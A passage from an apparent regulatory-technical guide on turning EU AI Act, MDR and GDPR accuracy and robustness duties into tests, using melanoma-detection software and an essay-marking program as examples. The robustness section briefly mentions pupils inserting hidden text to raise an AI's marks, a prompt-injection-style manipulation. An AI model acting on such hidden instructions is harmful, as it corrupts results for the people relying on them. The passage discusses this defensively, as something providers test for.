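2. Write a separate test specification for each duty, with all six entries, before looking for savings.
3. Compare the specifications. Share a test where the unit, the definition of an error and the cases match, and share only the data where they don't.
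4. Report results separately when they have different units or when one result could hide a failure in another.

The roles in step 1 are easy to confuse. According to GMP Publishing's *Dual application of MDR/IVDR and AI Act for AI-based medical devices*, the official guidance distinguishes the AI Act's "deployer" from the device rules' "user". In a hospital, the deployer will usually be the hospital, while the user may be a single dermatologist. The contract should also specify who reports errors to the manufacturer, since the person who discovers a false history works for the hospital but the people who can fix the software work for the manufacturer. According to Taylor Wessing, the Commission's draft guidance requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider within 24 hours.

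The manufacturer of the skin software can use most of the same clinical study for both the AI Act and the device rules. In both specifications the unit is a lesion, and a biopsy or later follow-up shows whether the software was right. The AI Act's specification may need more patients from some groups, but the manufacturer can recruit them for the same study.

The GDPR check can use reports from that study, but someone has to test them differently, by splitting each report into statements and comparing these with the patient's history. The study's patients may also be unrepresentative, because researchers often recruit extra people with melanoma to measure sensitivity, and these people are more likely to have had cancer before. A software fault that adds a cancer history to every report would then produce fewer false statements in the study than in ordinary use, so the manufacturer should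 also check a random sample of everyday reports.

Combining the results into one score would hide the failure. Suppose 1,000 reports contain 20,000 statements about patients' histories, and five are false, so 99.975% are correct. If the software's sensitivity is 83%, the two figures average about 91%. That average would meet a 90% threshold, even though the software misses about one melanoma in six and five statements still need correcting.

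Separate reports also help when one authority reads evidence prepared for another. Under Article 77, as amended in 2026, bodies that enforce fundamental rights law can ask the market surveillance authority for documents about an AI system when they need them for their work. A data protection authority investigating the false cancer history might therefore receive the manufacturer's test reports. It could learn almost nothing about the risk of false statements in patients' records from an accuracy figure of 91%.

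### Does the strictest rule cover the rest?

Meeting the strictest duty also meets the others if their specifications differ only in their pass marks. For example, suppose two specifications measure sensitivity on the same patients and define an error in the same way. If one requires the lower end of the interval for sensitivity to reach 85% and the other requires 90%, a product that meets the second also meets the first.

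The GDPR has no tolerated error rate, but that does not necessarily make it the strictest of the three laws. Software that never flagged a lesion would have a sensitivity of zero, yet its records could be perfectly accurate if it truthfully recorded each time that it had found nothing.

Starting from the device rules doesn't work either, because a change that improves one measure can worsen another. Suppose 10,000 patients each have one lesion examined, and 100 of the lesions are melanomas. The manufacturer adjusts the software to flag more lesions, which raises sensitivity from 90% to 97% and lowers specificity from 80% to 60%. The software now finds seven more melanomas, but false alarms rise from 1,980 to 3,960. If the reports present each alarm as a diagnosis of melanoma, the hospital has 1,980 more records with a false diagnosis. If they present it as a suspicion that a doctor must check,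 the records can remain accurate, but another 1,980 patients without melanoma need a follow-up examination.

The Commission has a new power to limit AI Act duties that a product law already covers. The power applies to each duty separately, so strict rules on clinical evidence would not excuse a manufacturer from an unrelated requirement. It does not extend to the GDPR.

According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, industry associations wanted manufacturers to have a single route through the device rules, and the European Parliament had proposed moving devices to the part of the AI Act where the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The final compromise did not include this change.

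### Official guidance on the overlap

The Commission and the EDPB are writing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR interact. In January 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, said the guidelines would come out that year. *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that a draft would go to public consultation within months. No draft appears to have been published by early December 2026.

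Officials' comments suggest that accuracy will not be prominent in the guidelines. Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, reports that an EDPB legal officer named transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability as areas the guidelines will cover. The guidelines may allow an organisation to put the two laws' impact assessments in one document while recognising that the assessments differ. That would be consistent with sharing data between accuracy tests but keeping the results separate.

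Commentators have compared the purposes of the two laws more than their accuracy duties. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, contrasts the Act's basis in product safety with the GDPR's basis in fundamental rights and lists nine areas where the laws interact. Accuracy is not one of them, although the right to correction could fall under "governance for data subject rights". At the conference that Roccia covers, Stephan Geering, a privacy officer at the education technology company Blackboard, observed that transparency serves different aims in the two laws. Accuracy does too, as the hospital's two cases illustrate.

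The EDPB's guidelines on the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, offer a partial analogy. EDPB (2026) reports that consultation respondents welcomed the EDPB's confirmation that the two laws have equal rank and must be interpreted compatibly. The AI Act and the GDPR are also EU regulations of equal rank, so a hospital should not expect compliance with one to excuse a breach of the other.

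The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026) give more specific advice on accuracy. They recommend that developers who scrape personal data for training choose reliable sources, record when they collected the data and validate it before training. These measures can reduce false or outdated information in the training data, but they would not reliably prevent a model from generating a false cancer history for a patient absent from that data.

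The European Parliament and Council have required the Commission to request standards that help manufacturers comply with both the AI Act and product laws where the two overlap. These standards could eventually give the skin software's manufacturer one agreed method for testing lesion classification under the AI Act and the MDR. The request does not cover the GDPR, so the hospital would still need its own way to check what the software writes about each patient.

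## Choosing the metric, the test data and the pass mark

Once a manufacturer knows which legal duty a test has to serve, it still has to make the four design choices that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify: metrics, balance, data and thresholds. Each of these seemingly technical choices depends on a judgment about which harms matter and how much.

Melanoma screening is a clear example of these judgments because the disease is rare and a missed cancer usually does far more harm than a false alarm. Suppose a health service plans to photograph the moles of 100,000 people, 200 of whom have melanoma. It is considering system A, which has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%.

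### Selecting metrics

System A finds 190 of the 200 melanomas and raises 19,960 false alarms. The table compares it with a program that answers "no melanoma" every time.

| | Always "no" | System A |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 0 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| False alarms | 0 | 19,960 |
| Classification accuracy | 99.8% | 80.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 87.5% |
| Positive predictive value | None (no flags) | 0.9% |
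| Negative predictive value | 99.8% | 99.99% |
| F1 score | 0 | 0.02 |

The useless program scores almost 20 percentage points higher on classification accuracy because the metric counts every error equally, so the other program's 19,960 false alarms outweigh the 190 cancers it finds.

Balanced accuracy reverses the result. It is the average of two rates:

balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

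*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) shows that this metric weights each error by the inverse of how common the true class is, so it is less neutral than it looks. In the screening programme there are 499 people without melanoma for every person with one, so a missed melanoma counts as much as 499 false alarms. In a test set where 10% of people have melanoma, it counts as much as nine false alarms. The makeup of the test set determines this weight, even if nobody has considered whether it is reasonable.

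The F-beta score combines sensitivity with positive predictive value (PPV):

F-beta = (1 + β²) × PPV × sensitivity / (β² × PPV + sensitivity)

The developer chooses β, and a value above 1 gives sensitivity more influence. With β = 1 the result is the F1 score, which is common in machine learning papers. F-beta ignores true negatives, so the 79,840 people whom system A correctly leaves unflagged don't count towards its score. Ferrer shows that if two systems' errors are equally harmful overall, F-beta is higher for the one that flags more people, whether or not the flags are right. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that β affects the score non-linearly, which makes it hard for an auditor to work out how much priority the developer gave each kind of error.

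Van Calster, Collins and colleagues examined 32 measures for models that estimate a patient's risk in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024). They checked whether a model with the correct probabilities would get the best expected score on each measure, and whether the measure was either purely statistical or properly accounted for the harm from each error. Only F1 failed both tests. When they corrected the probabilities of ADNEX, an ovarian cancer model, most of its summary classification scores got worse, although the probabilities had improved.

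Positive predictive value is more useful to the health service, which has to plan appointments. The service would examine about 106 people for every melanoma found. In a clinic where 10% of patients have melanoma, the same software would have a positive predictive value of about 35%, and doctors would examine about three people for every melanoma found.

The metric also has to suit the output that users see. AUROC is the probability that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it. For models that give doctors a probability, Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting AUROC with a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness and a plot of the scores in each group. But no AUROC value shows that a model is useful. If ADNEX divided all its probabilities by 100, its AUROC would stay the same, but doctors who followed it would stop recommending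 advanced surgery even for the women at highest risk. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) advises against AUROC when the user receives only a decision, such as "see a doctor", because AUROC doesn't test the threshold that produces the decision.

### Balancing the metrics

Suppose the health service has a second offer, System B, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. System B misses 30 melanomas instead of 10 but raises only 4,990 false alarms, so neither system is better on both measures.

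Expected cost makes the comparison explicit. For a yes-or-no system whose correct answers cost nothing, the formula is:

expected cost per person = (cost of a miss × prevalence × (1 − sensitivity)) + (cost of a false alarm × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

"Cost" here means any harm, not only money, and prevalence is the share of people who have the disease. If a false alarm costs 1 unit, the totals for 100,000 people are:

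| A missed melanoma costs | System A | System B | Cheapest fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20,960 | **7,990** | 20,000 (always "no") |
| 500 | 24,960 | **19,990** | 99,800 (always "yes") |
| 1,000 | **29,960** | 34,990 | 99,800 (always "yes") |

System B does better until a missed melanoma counts as much as about 749 false alarms, and system A does better above that. The last column shows whether a system is worth using at all. Ferrer recommends dividing the harm from a system's errors by the harm from the least harmful fixed answer, which is the same for every photograph. A result above 1 means that the system does more harm than that fixed answer. When a missed melanoma counts as much as 100 false alarms, system A scores 1.05.

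The choice of system depends as much on where it will be used as on how many false alarms a miss counts for. In the clinic where 10% of patients have melanoma, system A is better once a miss counts as much as 13.5 false alarms. A manufacturer who believes that a miss counts as much as 100 false alarms should therefore offer system B for screening and system A to the clinic.

A real comparison has the same structure. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies that tested dermatologists or AI on patients as they came to the clinic. In one study, with 59 melanomas and 150 other lesions, dermatologists had a sensitivity of 96.6% and a specificity of 29.3%, while one AI system had 88.1% and 78.8%. The dermatologists found about five more melanomas than the AI but raised about 74 more false alarms,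 so they did better if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. The true break-even ratio is probably lower, because the study understated the dermatologists' specificity. The researchers removed every lesion to check the diagnosis and counted some benign ones as false alarms even though the dermatologists had not recommended removing them.

### Whether such harms can share one scale

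Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that using a cost ratio means making the moral assumption that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health system. They describe this view as ethically controversial.

One answer is that the health service makes this trade whether or not anyone writes down the ratio. If it picks system A over system B, it accepts 14,970 more false alarms to find 20 more melanomas. This shows that the choice is unavoidable, but not that the two harms have a common unit. People choose between a well-paid job and one near their family, for example, without believing that pay and closeness to family have an exchange rate.

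Separate minimums for sensitivity and specificity seem to avoid the problem. FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026), a US rule for software that helps dermatologists assess suspicious lesions, comes close to this. It requires manufacturers to demonstrate a sensitivity of at least 90% for lesions that are likely to spread, or give a clinical reason for a lower figure. It sets no minimum specificity, but manufacturers must justify the figure they report.

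A minimum for sensitivity is not enough, since a program that flags everyone has a sensitivity of 100%. MelaFind, the first dermatology device that the FDA authorised, had a specificity of only 10%. According to Dermatology Times' *AI-enabled devices equip PCPs to provide specialty care*, its low specificity led to unnecessary biopsies, and it is no longer on the market. Van Calster and colleagues argue that "at least 90% sensitivity" has no basis in decision theory, because it can imply very different trade-offs depending on specificity and prevalence. A second minimum, for specificity, limits false alarms. But if no system meets both minimums, the health service has to relax one of them, and so must again weigh missed cases against false alarms.

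A better reply to the objection is that nobody needs to agree on an exact ratio. The ADNEX model helps surgeons decide whether a woman with an ovarian tumour needs advanced surgery. Doctors often use a threshold of 10%, which means they accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%, or from 19 unnecessary operations per necessary one down to three for every two. Van Calster and colleagues compared the options by net benefit:

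net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the threshold. On data from 894 women, ADNEX had a higher net benefit at every threshold in that range than operating on everyone or on no one. Clinicians could therefore agree to use the model even if they disagreed about the ratio.

The screening service can do the same. If its doctors and patients propose ratios between 100 and 500, system B is better at every ratio in that range. If they propose ratios between 300 and 1,500, the calculation doesn't show which system is better, and the technical documentation should say so. The service should also publish the number of misses and false alarms next to any total cost, because the two errors harm different people and a total doesn't show who is harmed.

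### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the specification requires the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to be at least 90%. If the system finds 95 of 100 melanomas, its observed sensitivity is 95%, but the interval starts at about 89%, so it fails. With 190 of 200 found, the observed sensitivity is the same, but the system passes because the interval starts at about 91%.

These figures use Wilson's method. With the simpler Wald method, found in many textbooks, the interval for 95 out of 100 starts at 90.7%, so the system would pass. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) compared interval methods on 24 medical imaging tasks and found that some were more reliable than others. The number of cases needed for a reliable interval ranged from a few dozen to several thousand, depending on the metric and the task. Intervals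 that are too narrow make developers overconfident, so the specification should name the method as well as the confidence level.

Only the melanomas in a test set count towards the sample size for sensitivity. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about programs that sort text into two classes, and the same reasoning applies to melanoma. If two tests each include 100 melanomas, one on 50,000 people measures sensitivity no more precisely than one on 1,000. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many melanomas, because the width shrinks with the square root of their number. If the true sensitivity is about 90%, an interval of plus or minus 5 points takes roughly 140 melanomas, and one of plus or minus 2.5 points takes about 550.

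A good system can also fail because the test is too small. With 200 melanomas, a system may miss at most 11 and still pass, so one with a true sensitivity of 95% would fail about 30% of the time. With 400 melanomas, its chance of failing drops to about 3%.

If the specification instead required only the observed sensitivity to reach 90%, a small test would favour the manufacturer, since weak systems would more often pass by luck. The choice of rule decides whether patients or the manufacturer bear the risk of a small sample. One commenter asked the FDA to require the lower end of the interval to exceed 90%. The final rule requires testing that demonstrates "at least 90% sensitivity" but doesn't specify whether the threshold applies to the observed sensitivity or the lower end of the interval.

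#### When the test finds no errors

If a system finds all 30 melanomas in a test, its observed sensitivity is 100%. The Wald method then gives a confidence interval from 100% to 100%. André and colleagues warn that such zero-width intervals are misleading because they hide the uncertainty about cases outside the test.

The rule of three is a better guide. If a test of n cases finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The rule generalises the earlier calculation for 300 chatbot answers, since the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 is close to 3/n when the error rate p is small. If a system misses none of the 30 melanomas in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%.

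The rule gives only an upper limit for the error rate. A developer who reports ordinary two-sided 95% intervals should use about 3.7/n instead.

### Choosing representative cases

To get 200 melanomas from a random sample, the manufacturer would have to examine about 100,000 people. Most developers therefore enrich the test set, meaning they include more people with the disease. A set of 200 melanomas and 1,800 harmless moles is much cheaper and measures sensitivity just as precisely.

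But an enriched test set gives misleading results for any metric that depends on prevalence. On this set, system A would raise 360 false alarms and have a positive predictive value of 35%, nearly 37 times its value in the screening programme. The developer can correct this by combining the error rates from the test with the prevalence expected in use:

PPV = sensitivity × prevalence / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

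Ferrer recommends the same substitution for expected cost. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) add that comparing the classification accuracy of systems tested at different prevalences is generally not meaningful.

The correction for prevalence works only if the melanomas and harmless moles in the test resemble those in the programme. In nine of the 11 studies that Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues reviewed, researchers selected patients whose lesions were pigmented or already looked suspicious. The reviewers think this selection probably raised the measured sensitivity and lowered the measured specificity, because it left out many of the benign lesions that doctors see every day.

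#### Several photographs of one person

Many patients have several photographs in a dataset. If some are in the training data and others in the test data, the system may do well on the test because it has already learned from that patient's skin. The developer should put all of a patient's photographs in either the training data or the test data. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that this gives a better estimate of how the system will perform on new patients, but makes it harder to balance the test set by features of the photographs, such as the camera.

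Several photographs of the same patient also make a test set look larger than it is. Suppose 200 photographs of melanomas come from 50 patients, four each, and the system's errors on the same patient have a correlation of 0.5. The test gives about as much information as 80 independent cases (200 divided by 1 + 3 × 0.5), so the confidence interval should be wider than it would be for 200 independent cases.

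Sensitivity also depends on whether a study counts patients or individual melanomas. One study in the review counted a patient as correctly diagnosed if the test detected any of that patient's melanomas. This raises sensitivity, because a patient with two melanomas counts as correctly diagnosed even if the test misses one.

#### Groups and their intersections

Developers often use stratified sampling, which keeps the share of chosen groups, such as men and women, the same in the training and test data. This is harder to do for several characteristics at once. Suppose half the people in a test set are women and 10% have dark skin, as in the population. All those with dark skin could still be men, so the test would not show how well the system works for women with dark skin. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that discrimination can go unnoticed in such intersections.

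No affordable test can include enough cases for every combination of sex, skin type and age. Two sexes, six skin types and four age bands make 48 groups, so a test with 200 melanomas would have about four per group. Even if the system found all four melanomas in one group, its true sensitivity there could still be below 50%. The manufacturer therefore has to decide in advance which groups are most at risk of poor results and collect extra cases from them. Its technical documentation has to report accuracy for relevant groups in any case.

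If there are too few test cases, the manufacturer or buyer can restrict how people use the system. British hospitals use an AI system called DERM to sort photographs of suspicious skin lesions. NICE, the body that advises England's health service on treatments, found in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) that most of the evidence on DERM came from people with white skin. The limited data on black and brown skin looked good, but NICE still requires a health professional to review those patients' cases while hospitals collect more evidence. NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left this recommendation unchanged.

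Diseases can form subgroups as well. DermaSensor reports that its handheld skin cancer device for family doctors had a sensitivity of 95.5% in a study with 224 malignant lesions. But MedTech Dive reports that sensitivity was only 88% for melanoma, compared with 98% and 99% for two cancers that are more common. The overall figure would mislead a buyer who cares most about melanoma.

#### When the answer key is wrong

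Every error count depends on the reference labels being right. For skin cancer, the usual reference is a pathologist's examination of removed tissue, and pathologists sometimes disagree. Suppose they wrongly label 20 of the 1,800 harmless moles in the enriched set as melanomas, and system A flags four of them, the same share as for other harmless moles. The system then appears to find 194 of 220 melanomas, a sensitivity of 88%, and would fail a 90% minimum because of the labelling errors.

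Bad labels can also make a system look more accurate than it is. If developers train and test it on labels from the same pathologists, it may learn their mistakes, and the test may count those mistakes as correct answers. The same problem can arise if researchers remove only the lesions that look suspicious and assume that the rest are harmless. If both the doctor and the system miss a melanoma, the test may then count the system's "no" as correct.

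Having several experts work separately can reduce such errors, and the developer should report how often they disagreed. Keeping the experts unaware of what the system or the treating doctor concluded also helps. In nine of the 11 studies in the review by Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, it was unclear whether the pathologists had already seen the dermatologists' diagnosis. The FDA rule for skin lesion software lets manufacturers choose the reference standard but requires them to justify it. Free text needs a different kind of answer key, since many answers can be correct.

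### Setting the pass mark

Developers often compare a system with human experts, but experts vary widely. In the review by Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, dermatologists' sensitivity for melanoma ranged from 41.8% to 96.6%, with a pooled value of 78.6%. A pass mark for sensitivity would therefore be about 79% if based on the average and about 97% if based on the best result. But the dermatologists who reached 96.6% had a measured specificity of 29.3%. If a pass mark combined their sensitivity with the best specificity, 97.0% from another study, no group in the review would have met it.

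Whether average performance is enough depends on the system's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients every year. Software that replaces these checks should do better than the dermatologists. A lower score might be acceptable for software that only helps family doctors decide whom to refer, because it adds a check that most patients didn't have before. The FDA rule instead requires manufacturers to show that doctors diagnose more accurately with the device than without it.

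A comparison with existing practice includes the delays patients face, as well as the care they get. NICE compared DERM with dermatologists who assess photographs remotely and with face-to-face appointments. Britain has too few dermatologists, and the health service had a backlog of 441,000 dermatology appointments in July 2024. A system slightly less accurate than a dermatologist might still help patients who would otherwise wait for months. But existing practice may be poor, and a system that only matches it would preserve its errors.

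A pass mark can also be based on the harm that people are willing to tolerate. Suppose the screening service will accept at most 10 missed melanomas among its 200, and its clinics can examine at most 6,000 people. The first limit requires a sensitivity of 95%, and the second a specificity of about 94%. System A meets only the first limit and system B only the second, so the service should use neither without changing the programme. It could, for example, screen only people at high risk, so that there are fewer false alarms for each melanoma found.

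This method also converts percentage points into numbers of patients. British dermatology services receive 1.2 million referrals a year. According to NICE, about 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and 6% of those turn out to be cancer, or roughly 43,000 people. If one system assessed all of them, each percentage point drop in sensitivity would mean missing cancer in about 430 more people every year.

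The AI Act also requires providers to take into account the state of the art, which indicates what good products can achieve. For skin lesion devices, this would once have been a low standard. Nevisense, which the FDA authorised in 2017, has a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 34%, according to Dermatology Times. A rival could easily have beaten that specificity and still have sent most people with harmless lesions for a biopsy. Published figures may also come from different kinds of patients, so a fair comparison requires testing the products on the same cases.

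Tolerable harm is the best starting point for a legal pass mark, because an "appropriate" level has to be acceptable to the people affected. The other three methods only show what doctors or products currently achieve, but they are still useful as checks. If a system causes tolerable harm but does clearly worse than existing practice or rival products, its provider needs a good reason for selling it. The main difficulty is that people disagree about what is tolerable, so the provider should record whom it consulted and the range of answers it got.

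### Common faults

The AI Act requires providers to fix their thresholds before testing, but a developer can keep to its threshold and still defeat the purpose of this rule by testing several versions of a system and reporting only the best result. Suppose it tests ten versions, each with a true sensitivity of 90%, on the same 100 melanomas. If the versions made independent errors, there would be a 45% chance that at least one detected 95 or more. Real versions tend to make similar errors, so the chance would be lower, but the best result would still overstate the system's sensitivity. The developer should choose the version on other data and use the final test set once.

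The same problem arises if the developer uses the test data to choose the threshold, the score above which the system flags a mole. For systems that give users a decision, *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* rejects results such as "the false alarm rate at 95% sensitivity" if the developer used the test data to find the threshold that gives 95% sensitivity. In use, nobody knows the right answers in advance, so the developer can't adjust the threshold to keep sensitivity at 95%.

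A report can also appear to contain a pass mark when it doesn't. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for checking AI systems against the AI Act, lists "better than baseline" as a fault because the phrase sets no absolute level. It also lists as a fault any threshold that applies only to the model, not the whole system. A skin cancer model could meet such a threshold while the app around it rejects half the photographs that users take.

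Developers and journalists can make a system look better by choosing which metric to report. Philpott (2024) reports in *NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics’ DERM AI melanoma tool* that DERM had a negative predictive value of 99.8%, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists who saw patients face to face. Someone who reads this as "99.8% accurate" would conclude that DERM is almost never wrong, but the figure covers only the people DERM clears. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss an app with "99.8% accuracy", a figure that may involve the same confusion, since the headline they cite refers to accuracy "in ruling out cancer".

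Negative predictive value also depends on prevalence. A system that cleared everyone would reach 99.8% in the screening programme but only 94% among urgent British referrals, 6% of whom have cancer. A value of 99.8% would therefore be worthless as evidence of accuracy in the screening programme but fairly strong evidence among the referrals, provided the system also clears enough people to be useful.

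The last fault is a test set that doesn't match the conditions of use. *ComplianceAtlas* lists laboratory-only evaluation as a separate gap. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?*, a review of earlier reviews, shows how much results can vary between and within settings. One review of apps that people use on themselves found sensitivities from 0% to 97%, while a review of AI for photographs in primary care gave a pooled sensitivity of 90%. A company that sells an app to the public can't rely on the 90% figure, because its users will take their own photographs and choose which moles to check.

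## Turning the robustness duty into tests

A representative test set shows how accurate a system is under the conditions its provider expects. The AI Act also requires the system to cope with problems such as dirty scanners, failed servers and attempts to manipulate it. The essay-marking program could face all three. It also runs on another company's language model, and its maker may later retrain it on marks that the program helped to set.

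### Accidents and attacks

Article 15(4), as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those arising from its interaction with people or other systems. Article 15(5) requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. The Act treats resilience to errors and faults as robustness and resilience to attacks as cybersecurity, so the legal category depends mainly on whether the cause is accidental or deliberate. For example, a blurred scan of an essay falls under paragraph 4, while hidden text that a pupil inserts to raise the mark falls under paragraph 5.

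Machine learning researchers usually call both of these robustness. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes adversarial robustness, against deliberate attacks, from non-adversarial robustness, against natural changes such as noise or distribution shift. A provider that cites a "robustness" result in its documentation should therefore check which kind it is.

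Evidence that a system withstands accidental errors is only weak evidence that it withstands attacks. Suppose one in 10,000 small changes to an essay raises its mark by 20 points. A tester who tries 300 random changes has a 97% chance of finding none of these, but an attacker would not search at random and so may find one sooner.

Some cases are hard to classify. Pupils who discover that the program rewards long words may fill their essays with them. They are trying to alter the output, but they are allowed to submit essays and choose their own words. The company should test for this anyway, since paragraph 4 mentions interaction with people and paragraph 5 may apply too.

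### How resilient is resilient enough

Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, which suggests that a provider can stop once the system is good enough. Read literally, "as resilient as possible" would make the word "appropriate" pointless and oblige the essay company to keep adding backup servers for as long as it could. The Act would also require more protection against blurred scans than against attacks, because paragraph 5 only requires security solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".

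Both phrases have a purpose if paragraph 1 sets the level a system must reach and paragraph 4 requires further measures that are technically feasible and proportionate to the risk. No court has confirmed this reading, since the duty does not apply yet.

On this reading, a passing score is not always enough. Suppose the program must come within five points of the examiners' mark on 80% of scanned essays, and it does so on 82%. If a message asking schools to rescan blurred pages would raise the result to 88% at almost no cost, the company would struggle to explain why it left the message out. Its documentation should list the measures it considered and explain why it rejected any of them.

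### Two programs and a disputed verdict

Suppose two companies sell essay-marking programs. On typed essays, system A comes within five points of the examiners' marks on 92% of essays and system B on 84%. On scanned handwriting, A falls to 85% and B to 82%.

The simplest robustness metric is the drop:

drop = result under normal conditions − result under the disturbance

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a ratio instead, capped at 1 so that a system gets no extra credit for improving:

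robustness ratio = min(result under the disturbance / result under normal conditions, 1)

A third option is worst-case performance, the lowest result in any of the tested conditions.

| | System A | System B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed essays | 92% | 84% | A |
| Scanned essays | 85% | 82% | A |
| Drop | 7 points | 2 points | B |
| Robustness ratio | 0.92 | 0.98 | B |
| Worst-case performance | 85% | 82% | A |
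| Marks more than five points out, among 20,000 essays of which a quarter are scanned | 1,950 | 3,300 | A |

B is more robust on both the drop and the ratio, but a school that chose it for that reason would get 1,350 more bad marks a year. Both metrics compare a system only with itself, so a poor system can do well on them because it has little accuracy to lose.

The drop is still informative. A's result may keep falling on scans worse than those in the test. Its larger gap also matters if most pupils who write by hand attend schools with few computers, even though A serves those pupils better than B does. A school that has read only the 92% figure will trust the marks on scanned essays too much.

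Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, combine a minimum with a limit on the drop:

pass mark = max(floor, claimed level − tolerated drop)

The floor comes from the state of the art, such as a published benchmark, and the claimed level comes from the provider's technical documentation. The provider records the floor, the claimed level and the tolerated drop with their sources, so an assessor can dispute them. This is better than an unexplained threshold, but it can produce odd verdicts. Suppose the floor is 80%, the tolerated drop is five points, and each company claims its result on typed essays. Program A needs 87% on scans and fails, while program B needs 80% and passes. A's company could pass with the same program by claiming 90%, which would lower the required score to 85%.

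A better rule for this product would set the same minimum for every program. It would treat a large drop as a reason to investigate and to declare separate figures for typed and scanned essays.

A provider can raise worst-case performance by leaving a difficult condition out of the test. Worst-case performance also doesn't show whether the same cases fail in every condition. Suppose a program marks 90 of 100 essays acceptably in each of ten conditions. It could fail on the same ten essays every time, so that 90 are marked acceptably in all conditions, or on a different ten each time, so that none are. If a pupil's essay could be marked under any of these conditions, the company should also report the share of essays marked acceptably in all of them.

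### Small changes to one input

Local robustness concerns a single input x and all versions of it, x′, within a stated distance ε:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here f is the system. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), gives the example of a picture of a car that the system must still classify as a car after a five-degree rotation. For marks out of 100, the company would allow a small tolerance, such as two points. In its non-binding guide, AESIA uses "sensitivity" to mean how much the output changes with the input, not the share of true cases a system finds.

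The formula for local robustness does not include the right answer, so a program that gave every essay a score of 50 would count as perfectly robust. A local robustness result therefore needs to be reported with a measure of accuracy.

Distance is also harder to define for text than for pictures. AESIA describes a test for software that detects false police reports, in which the tester randomly changes 5% of the words in each report and compares the outputs. If a changed word is "not", the correct classification may change too, and an unchanged output could be wrong. Someone therefore has to check that the altered reports still mean the same thing.

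Trying many variants can find failures but can't rule them out. A certified bound is a mathematical proof that no variant within ε changes the output. Suppose part of the essay program decides whether a scanned page is legible, and gets 92 of 100 pages right. For 60 of those 92 pages, engineers prove that no brightness change of up to 10% alters the decision. For another 25, they find a change that does. For the remaining seven, they find neither a proof nor a failure. The component is therefore right across the whole brightness range on 60% to 67% of the 100 pages.

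Undecided cases are common because the methods that scale to large networks use approximations, and may fail to prove a property even when it holds. Many methods also need access to the model's weights, which a company that rents a language model usually doesn't have. A proof that a system tolerates changes in an image's brightness doesn't show that it tolerates other changes, such as a coffee stain.

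### Consistency over time

One candidate metric for the consistent performance that Article 15(1) requires is the variance of the results over T tests:

variance = sum of (result in test t − average result)² / (T − 1)

A program that scores 91%, 89%, 90% and 90% in four exam sessions has a standard deviation, the square root of the variance, of 0.8 points. One that scores 98%, 82%, 97% and 83% has the same average but a standard deviation of 8.7. With 400 essays in each session, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so only the second program's variation needs explaining. A program that improves steadily from 84% to 93% has a standard deviation of 3.9, but no school would object to the improvement. A minimum score for every session is therefore usually a better pass mark than a limit on variance.

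A system's test results can change even if the model doesn't. Paul and Nandy examined a chatbot for regulated financial advice that looked up information in 84,000 documents. Its operators rebuilt the document index every week without retesting the system. After three rebuilds in six weeks, the rate of made-up answers on a fixed set of 500 questions had risen from 3.2% to 7.1%. The company had assessed the system before release, but its procedures didn't call for another assessment when the index was rebuilt. A specification should therefore set a calendar interval for retesting and name the changes that trigger a new test, including changes to documents, instructions and settings.

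### Planning the tests

AESIA recommends setting robustness objectives and metrics, planning and running experiments, analysing and interpreting the results, and then deciding whether the system is robust enough or needs another round. The objectives have to be specific. According to Owotogbe and colleagues, anyone claiming robustness must state what is being tested, what behaviour is acceptable and under which condition, because evidence about one kind of change does not carry over to another. For example, "robust to poor scans" can't be tested until it is restated as something like "within five points on at least 80% of essays scanned at 150 dots per inch".

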